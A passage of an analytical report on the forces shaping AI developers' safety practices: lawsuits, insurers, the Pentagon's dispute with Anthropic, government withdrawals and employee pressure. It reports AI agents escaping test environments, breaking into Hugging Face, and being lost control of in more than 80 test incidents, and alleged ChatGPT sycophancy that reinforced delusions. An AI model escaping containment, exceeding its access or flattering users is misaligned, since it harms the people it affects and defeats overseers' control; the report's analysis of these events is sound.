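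Three cases don't fit this pattern. Google and xAI were late to publish documents that would have been very little burden and that their rivals were also publishing, so a company can break even an easy promise through neglect. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use during its dispute with the Pentagon, at considerable cost and though not all its rivals supported it. OpenAI kept its rule about Critical models in August, when doing so was expensive and Anthropic was saying publicly that it did not need to pause. SB 53 applied, but it caps penalties at $1m per violation, far less than the delay was likely to cost.

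The break-in probably explains OpenAI's conduct better than the law does, because it had given the company its own reasons to want better safeguards. By the time DuPont finally kept its conditional promise on CFCs, it too had come to see an advantage in doing so. Neither case shows that the written promise was useless. A rule agreed in calmer times can settle what "stopping" means and who has to order it, and OpenAI applied its rule to Astra within a day of deciding that the model might be Critical.

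There is also a risk of concluding, after the fact, that any promise a company kept was easy to keep. Anthropic described the burden of ASL-3 as reasonable after taking it on. A fairer test would be to estimate the burden beforehand, for example in weeks of delay, and then observe what the company does when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic may soon provide such a test. Johnson reported that Amodei could extend the delay if he is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also plans to publish policy proposals on the pace of AI development that month. If a rival releases a stronger model before then, waiting will put Anthropic at a greater competitive disadvantage.

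## Lawsuits, insurers and government buyers acting on AI developers

A developer can't rewrite a court order or a customer's contract on its own, as it can its own promises. Bereaved families, state attorneys general, insurers and the US government can change what an AI company gains or loses by its conduct. The families have had the clearest results so far, in features that protect children.

### Chatbots and children

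Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines argued that ChatGPT was a defective product, that OpenAI had failed to warn users about it, and that the company had been negligent. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can owe damages for a dangerous design even if it took reasonable care. The family had a written record of the conversations, and alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but the company never intervened. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

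On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI admitted in an essay that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and promised parental controls. It launched them on 29 September, 34 days later. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. But the teenager has to accept the link, and can avoid the controls by using ChatGPT without logging in.

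The lawsuit probably made OpenAI move faster, since OpenAI cited recent cases in its essay as the reason for sharing its plans early. But OpenAI was under other pressure. The day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about harm to children. In September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies with chatbots, including OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have obstructed OpenAI's planned restructuring, also wrote to the company about young people's safety. OpenAI may also have been working on the controls already.

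Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, changed its product after several lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the company announced new protections for minors the same day. Two Texas families sued that December. Three days later, Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and said parental tools would follow. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case and let her argue that the app was a defective product. More families sued in September. On 29 October the company said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, starting on 25 November.

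The company gave up far more with that last step than with a parental dashboard, because it removed the main thing some customers used the product for. Lawsuits weren't the only possible reason. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and two US senators had introduced a bill the day before to ban such chatbots for minors. Still, Character.AI made changes after lawsuits often enough that coincidence is unlikely. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms.

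Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children. On 14 October eight more states each sued the company in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. The states say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to hurt themselves or others.

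The eight states are suing under consumer protection law. They accuse OpenAI of misleading customers about a risk it knew of, so they can focus on what the company told the public, whereas the Raines have to show that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this approach had already won $942m from Meta and that OpenAI faces dozens of private suits. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Meta had agreed to an $18bn settlement over children's safety before the eight states sued. That settlement equals about eight months of OpenAI's revenue at its second-quarter rate.

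OpenAI answered the eight states by pointing to its existing protections, including ChatGPT for Teens, which it had introduced in August. The October suits can't have caused those protections. Florida's suit came two months before ChatGPT for Teens and may have contributed to it, but the company had been adding protections for teenagers for almost a year by then.

### Suits over frontier development

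The autumn suits also asked courts to control how companies develop their models. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Some of the eight states want a court to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values.

After Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports both the request and the statement, and says the request was still pending in November. An OpenAI agent's escape from its test environment on 20 September explains the pause better than Florida's request does, because the company had stopped training in response to the escape.

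On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a court order stopping the companies from developing more advanced models. Their claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares. Californian cities and counties used the same doctrine against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305m after 19 years of litigation.

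The nonprofits rely heavily on the executives' own warnings, using the companies' moral seriousness as evidence against them. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". It also lists recent incidents in which AI agents allegedly got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the nonprofits win, company lawyers will probably advise executives to talk less about danger, much as lawyers discourage hacked companies from writing down what went wrong.

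The suit also faces a hurdle that a state's suit wouldn't, because private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property through the unfair practice. California's courts have let some organisations meet that test by showing that they diverted resources to deal with the practice, but a judge may hesitate to halt an entire industry on that basis. Anthropic announced its six-week delay later that month, but no public evidence links the delay to the suit.

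California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face, relying on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public. The company allegedly told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27. If so, investigators have already obtained information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

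Bonta wants court orders, the profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The penalties OpenAI faces therefore depend on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. Courts can instead count each misleading message a company sent. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson calculated this way, at $1,250 per violation.

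OpenAI objects that Bonta is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company's spokesman listed steps it has taken since July, such as publishing technical reports and strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI began that work before Bonta announced his investigation in September, and months before the suit. The prospect of a lawsuit may still have influenced the company, since any lawyer would have seen the risk as soon as its agents broke into another company.

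| Lawsuit | Legal theory | Change in practice since filing |
|---|---|---|
| Families against Character.AI, 2024–25 | Defective product, negligence | Under-18s lost open-ended chats; several families settled |
| Raines against OpenAI, August 2025 | Defective product, failure to warn, negligence | Parental controls within five weeks |
| Florida against OpenAI, June 2026 | Misleading claims about safety | ChatGPT for Teens in August, though the cause is unclear |
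| Eight states against OpenAI, October 2026 | Consumer protection | None visible |
| Four nonprofits against five developers, November 2026 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | None traceable to the suit |
| California against OpenAI, November 2026 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | None visible; OpenAI's new safeguards came earlier |

### Why child safety moved first

The simplest reason is that most lawsuits need someone who has already been hurt. A parent can show a court the conversations their child had. Nobody can yet sue over a biological attack that an AI model might help with, and after a large enough attack, the developer might be unable to pay. In the Hugging Face case, California had an actual victim, and the state sued within four months.

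The remedies also differ in how much they burden the developer. OpenAI could add parental controls without delaying its next model or losing ground to a rival, and it stood to bear much of the harm itself through damages and bad publicity. A precaution against catastrophe, however, may take months and mostly protect people outside the company. Even Character.AI's restriction, the most burdensome of these changes, affected only one group of users and didn't stop the company from improving its technology.

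Juries also know roughly what a safe product for a 14-year-old looks like, and the social media cases had given lawyers a model to follow. Judges have no equivalent standard for securing model weights or monitoring thousands of agents. SB 53 may help supply one, because a court can at least compare a developer's conduct with its published framework.

Some of the difference between consumer products and frontier research may only be in what outsiders can see. A company announces parental controls to reassure parents, but it has reasons to keep quiet about tighter security. Fear of liability could be changing frontier research in ways nobody has reported. But the best documented changes in that research followed accidents and test results, and no plaintiff has yet won a ruling that would require such a change.

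### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Many insurers have tried to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted wording for several kinds of business liability policy that would exclude claims arising from almost any use of AI. AIG and Great American also asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, began offering insurers an optional exclusion for generative AI.

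An insurance exclusion returns the risk to the customer, which may make the customer more careful, but it provides no guidance on what to fix. Trout and colleagues report that about 60% of business leaders admit to slowing their use of AI because they worried about errors, and that over 90% want insurance designed for AI. Developers therefore have a commercial interest in making their models insurable. The insurers in Trout's group may be overstating the demand.

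Some companies sell AI insurance, usually after inspecting the system. Munich Re has offered policies since 2018 that pay if a model performs worse than promised, and it examines the model first. Armilla, which sells cover through Lloyd's of London, also assesses systems beforehand. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, ties its insurance to an audit against its own standard, which includes tests for data leaks and harmful output.

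These conditions mostly affect businesses that use AI or build products on it, whose risks are easier to test than a frontier developer's. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the company that supplied the underlying model. This protects insurers from many simultaneous claims, but it leaves uncovered the losses that a frontier developer is best placed to prevent.

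Developers can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, though some people familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5bn for using pirated books, five times OpenAI's reported maximum cover, in a case that involved no injuries. In a passage the nonprofits quote, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

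OpenAI has reportedly considered setting aside investors' money or creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Trout would bar developers from using a captive to meet an insurance requirement. A captive may help a company save for future losses, but it is unlikely to refuse its owner cover or demand a delay its owner doesn't want.

For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government backing. They compare the danger to the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover and construction projects stalled. They estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100bn in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way. Government backing would prevent some of that loss, but developers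 might take less care if they expected taxpayers to pay, so the state would have to attach safety conditions to its help.

No insurer is publicly known to have changed how a frontier developer trains, tests or releases a model. Developers don't have to carry insurance, and the coverage available is too small to give an insurer much influence.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A large customer has far more influence than an insurer and can use it to weaken a developer's restrictions. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m.

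Anthropic had already loosened its rules for these customers. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude.

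In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

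Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening either to label Anthropic a danger to national security or to treat it as essential to national security. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" comply.

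The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within a week, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several others had begun to remove or block Claude. Anthropic was supposed to continue supplying the military for up to six months while the military found a replacement.

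The contract was worth at most about $25m a quarter to Anthropic, whose revenue passed $11.5bn in the second quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat, because Amazon and Google supply the computing power that Anthropic needs and also sell services to the military. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

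The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, the official who had written the case against the company emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" and attached new contract wording. In April, Anthropic offered agencies its Mythos model to help secure software. NASA, which had cut off at least some access to Claude, reportedly began using Mythos.

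#### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the designation under that law and most of the wider ban. Semafor noted that her ruling eased fears that Anthropic would become a pariah and lose customers outside defence.

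On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public views, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to stop all business with the company. But she agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

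The other law, from 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under it. In April that court refused to suspend the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm but gave more weight to the military's needs during a war.

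The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic has no remote switch in models it has already supplied, but the majority reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military can't use old versions forever. The majority also concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, rather than for its opinions on AI safety.

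Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deliberate, deceptive subversion, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

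#### Customers, rivals and their staff

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Altman later admitted that OpenAI had rushed, and added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. It is unclear whether that wording restricts the military more than existing law did.

Staff at rival companies supported Anthropic more than their employers did. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the Washington case in their personal capacities, and OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the deal. Technology trade associations, retired military officers and 149 former judges also backed Anthropic in court. The trade associations had a commercial interest, since any of their members could face the same treatment.

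Some of the public seems to have rewarded Anthropic for refusing, since Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store after the ban. Defence contractors, however, had an incentive to avoid the company. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. An investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. had already abandoned a planned stake worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

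The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, makes the best case for the Pentagon. It argues that a company may decline the government's business, but shouldn't let its products become part of military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations, which elected leaders should control. This is a serious argument against letting Anthropic set terms for the military, but it doesn't justify punishing the company after it offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

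Anthropic kept both restrictions despite losing the contract and being threatened with a wider boycott. This is one of the better examples of a developer accepting a large risk for a moral commitment, though the company also had other reasons to refuse. Giving way would have angered many of its staff and damaged the reputation that attracts them, and an AI system that killed the wrong people would have been a disaster for its maker. The department still got what it wanted, because it could buy from other suppliers. By September it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and the remaining suppliers had seen a company lose its contract for refusing the department's terms.

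### Purchasing rules that ask for more safety

Some government purchasing rules push towards caution. Since April 2025 the White House budget office has required civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. High-impact systems are those that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety, such as whether someone gets a benefit. By April 2026 agencies were supposed to stop any use that didn't comply, but their own officials can grant waivers, and the rule exempts national security systems. In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told officials to draft certifications in which AI suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, bias and civil rights violations.

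A supplier that wants these contracts has a reason to document how its product behaves. But the rules cover particular uses of AI, not how developers secure their models or decide whether to release them, and no frontier developer is known to have changed those practices to win a civilian contract. A government could ask for much more, for example by refusing to buy from any developer without an outside audit, just as medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials. Developers would find that threat harder to ignore if several governments and large companies made it together, since the Pentagon dispute suggests that a leading developer can survive losing one buyer.

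### Withdrawal by order

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. No lawsuit against an AI developer has taken a frontier model off the market.

An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, yet OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice. After seeing Anthropic lose two products, a company would probably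 treat an official request almost as an order.

State power of this kind works regardless of what a company's managers believe or how much money they stand to lose, but how carefully it is used depends on the officials in charge. The administration that withdrew Anthropic's models in June had tried in February to make the company remove limits on how the military could use them. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. A developer that doesn't know what the government is testing for can't easily prepare by making its models safer, and may instead focus on staying on good terms with officials.

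## What managers and AI company staff say moved them

Outsiders rarely see the meetings where companies decide whether to install a safeguard. Those present can say what persuaded them, but they may misremember, flatter themselves or want something from whoever is listening. Managers in older industries have mostly given their reasons to researchers who promised anonymity, while AI company staff have mostly given theirs in public, in court or to reporters.

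### Why polluters say they comply

In the second half of 2000, the EPA announced a penalty against a Colorado electroplating company that had let toxic metals run into Denver's sewers despite 56 warnings. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) chose this case and seven others, then surveyed 233 facilities in the same industries and states to find out whether punishing one company makes others more careful.

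About 89% of the managers remembered at least one recent fine against another company, but only 42% recognised the case from their own industry when an interviewer described it. About 63% said hearing about another company's penalty had at some point led them to act. Most often they had reviewed their environmental programme, though about a third of all the managers had also installed new equipment.

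Fear of punishment does not seem to explain this, because the managers who thought polluters were most likely to be caught and fined were not the most likely to act. Managers also knew little about how large the fines were. Of those who guessed the fine in a case like the one from their industry, 68% guessed too low by roughly a factor of ten. Yet managers who could describe particular cases were much more likely to have acted.

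Thornton and colleagues think most of these companies already meant to obey the law, so news of a fine mainly reminded managers to check that their own company was still complying. It also reassured them that competitors who cheated would be punished. About 85% considered the penalty in their industry's case reasonable, and most of the rest thought it too lenient. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls in the Second World War, estimated that 20% of people would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the 5% were caught.

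The survey can't prove this explanation. Managers reported their own conduct. They answered about anything they had ever done, but gave only their beliefs about risk on the day of the survey. American environmental enforcement was also more than 25 years old by then, and Thornton and colleagues suggest that publicised penalties may matter more when a regulatory programme is young, as AI regulation is now.

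The same researchers interviewed managers at 34 electroplating and chemical companies for *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004). The electroplaters had a median of 32 employees, and 60% saw only two choices, to comply or to close. One manager described his boss's reason for spending money on the environment as "Fear basically". Few had worked out the odds of a fine. After years of inspections, they assumed that anyone who broke the rules would eventually be caught.

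Almost half the companies also said they complied because it was the right thing to do. These managers probably meant it, but several doubted that their good intentions would hold if compliance were expensive. One hoped his firm would stay prudent without enforcement, but admitted that he would look at what other firms were doing before spending $80,000 or $90,000.

Managers also misjudged their own reasons. One credited her company's ethics for its improvements and insisted that regulation had nothing to do with its new storage tanks, although the work coincided with a federal deadline for upgrading underground tanks. Interviewees at several chemical companies began by praising Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, but rarely mentioned it when asked why they had made a specific change. So managers' explanations of specific decisions are probably better evidence of motive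 than their accounts of the company's values.

### The social licence to operate

Most of the large chemical companies cared little about fines but feared the publicity that came with them. They often did more than the law required to protect what many executives call their *social licence*, which is the acceptance of their activities by neighbours and the wider public. If a company loses it, residents may oppose its next permit, customers may leave and inspectors may visit more often.

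Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The mills typically released less than 40% of the water pollution their permits allowed. One had spent $13m on odour controls that no law required, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. A manager there said, "The driver is to pacify the community."

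The neighbours had no formal power to make the mill do this, so they worked through people who did. New Zealand's planning law lets residents object when a mill wants to change its permit, and one mill faced 169 submissions. Greenpeace organised a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper, which worried Canadian mills that exported to Europe. A good reputation protected some mills. When Greenpeace considered campaigning against one that had earned its neighbours' trust, the locals were so hostile that Greenpeace looked for another target.

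Two mills in the same American state, under the same regulators, show how much neighbours can matter. The cleaner mill stood on a city's waterfront, in view of office workers and several environmental groups, while the dirtier one was the main employer in a remote company town. The dirtier mill's owner was more profitable than the average company in the study, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the researchers couldn't quantify social pressure, and some mills under heavy pressure ignored it.

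The social licence gives companies a business reason to heed other people's objections, so managers who talk about being good neighbours may be describing a duty, a business risk or both. It works badly when outsiders can't detect the harm or trace it to a particular company, and when the company is little known. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, a study based on interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found that these pressures were generally weak and that ordinary regulation remained essential. Competition also limits the licence. The paper company Champion spent $330m modernising and cleaning up a mill in North Carolina, then had to compete while carrying those costs when pulp prices fell, and it sold the mill in 1999.

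Leading AI developers are famous, so they have a reputation to lose. But almost nobody outside an AI company can tell whether it monitors its models properly, whereas people who live near a pulp mill can smell it. One chemical manager said he worried most about "the people 300 yards outside the perimeter fence". At an AI developer, the people best placed to notice a problem are its own employees.

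### Executives who already believe that responsibility pays

Campaigners who make the business case for corporate social responsibility (CSR) usually assume that executives don't believe it yet, that evidence would convince them, and that they would then spend money on CSR. HSE Now's *Most Executives Believe in the Business Case for CSR* lists these assumptions and describes them as untested. Sebastian Hafenbrädl and Daniel Waeger tested them in four studies.

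In one study, 47 executives played a game in which they predicted companies' profits from information about the companies' social conduct. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, those who regarded the market economy as fundamentally fair expected responsible companies to do better financially. This outlook is common among executives. IESE Business School's *Social responsibility* (2017) reports that people trained in business, economics or law are more likely to hold it, and that executives generally believe in the business case for social responsibility.

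Another study asked 105 managers and executives how willing they were to invest in responsible projects. Those who thought markets were fair believed more strongly that such projects pay, but were no more willing to invest in them. They also felt less moral outrage about the problems the projects were meant to fix, and the two effects cancelled out.

Belief in profit does have some effect, because otherwise the weaker outrage should have left these managers less willing to invest than the others. A business case may still persuade someone who is already angry about the problem. But a campaigner who spends a meeting proving that safety is profitable will often be telling executives what they already think. Klaus Weber, a management professor at Northwestern University, offers a simpler explanation for their inaction. He says executives see more worthwhile projects than they have time for and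 pick the easiest to start. He advises campaigners to bring something ready to adopt.

AI executives may differ from Hafenbrädl and Waeger's sample, because many trained as scientists and several have said for years that the technology they are building could kill everyone.

### What founders wrote before the lawyers arrived

Founders of AI companies often say they started them to make AI safer. Saying so attracts recruits and reassures governments, so they risk little and may well benefit. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, produced better evidence because it made public what the founders had written to one another, and in private notes, years earlier.

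In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email shows that the moral argument for founding OpenAI was an argument for joining a race. It isn't a neutral record of Altman's beliefs, because he was trying to recruit Musk, who was known to worry about AI.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote about both money and morality in his diary, which he presumably didn't write to persuade anyone. In 2017, while the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that it would be morally bankrupt to take the nonprofit away from Musk. OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary selectively, so the excerpts may give a misleading picture of his motives.

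Lying under oath is a crime, but sworn witnesses can still be wrong. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever testified about the long memo he had written before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He said most of his evidence had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked it with others. The memo was mainly about Altman's honesty, so the testimony doesn't establish how much fear of unsafe AI influenced the board. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI had strayed from its mission, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

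Dario Amodei said in a 2024 interview that he left OpenAI to found Anthropic because it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. He said people with a different vision should go and build it with colleagues they trust. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, promising to keep its work free of short-term commercial pressure. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and described it as a safer alternative to OpenAI.

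### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described itself to a different audience, potential investors, in its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Under American securities law, investors can sue a company over a materially misleading statement or omission in such a filing, even an honest mistake. Companies therefore have a strong reason to disclose dangers, and they lose very little by listing too many. For this reason, Anthropic's warning about existential risk doesn't tell us much about how worried its executives are. Nolan reported that the company also listed Amodei's reputation among its risks.

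Anthropic's written plans are more informative. Mowshowitz reads them as saying that the company will host outside evaluators unilaterally, but considers its other proposals for slowing AI development worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts them. He also reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If executives intended to give up much of that business for safety, hiding this would expose them to lawsuits.

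On the other hand, they were selling shares, and talk of sacrifice might have lowered the price. A month later Anthropic announced its six-week delay. The electroplater who would look at what other firms were doing before writing a large cheque was in much the same position, though Anthropic has now made at least one sacrifice without waiting for everyone else.

### Staff who speak out

AI researchers can put moral pressure on their employers in ways that outsiders can't, because they know what is happening, they are expensive to replace, and executives have to face them at work. It is hard to say how many of them want to use that power. The survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing* included people from leading laboratories, but its questions were about what companies should do, so it doesn't show what moved the people inside them. Signatures on open letters are poor evidence too,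 because someone who doesn't sign may disagree, be afraid or just be busy.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the danger was.

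Anonymity protects these people from being fired for honesty, but it also protects them if they exaggerate. Their financial interests probably discourage exaggeration, since employees who own shares gain little from saying publicly that the next product may be unsellable. Two dozen sources, some from outside the companies, can't show what share of the staff agrees. Some of their colleagues have said similar things under their own names. Mills quotes Anthropic's head of alignment research, who wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

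OpenAI and Anthropic both replied, but neither reply shows whether the staff had changed anyone's mind. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us".

Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI describes one failed attempt in more detail. Kim joined in 2024 and soon had a leadership position. According to Claims Journal, he alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to company leaders. If this is true, Musk's stated concern for safety was not enough to make the manager directly below him act on it.

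No court has tested these allegations, and Kim is asking for damages. He now runs the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the same issue. The legal claim may also have influenced how he describes his complaints. California's main whistle-blower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, so a plaintiff benefits from having warned about lawbreaking. Kim's lawyers argue that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law. His complaints to Ba may have sounded more like a moral appeal at the time. Since January 2026, SB 53 has also protected some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

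### Staff who leave

A resignation is better evidence of conviction than a signature, because the person gives up a salary and often shares. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both for himself and for the organisation. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though no public evidence connects the two events.

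Leaving may also be easier than it looks. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities when he resigned in May 2024, and he was working at Anthropic by the end of that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up far more, estimated that summer that about half of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had left.

Each departure draws more attention to the warning but makes the company's remaining staff less likely to repeat it. In the earlier example of 40 researchers who would quit over an unsafe release, their threat counted for $80m in the company's calculation, but it counts for nothing once they have left. If the researchers who worry most keep moving to the most careful developer, that company becomes more careful and the others less so. The overall effect is harmful if the least careful company determines how fast the industry moves.

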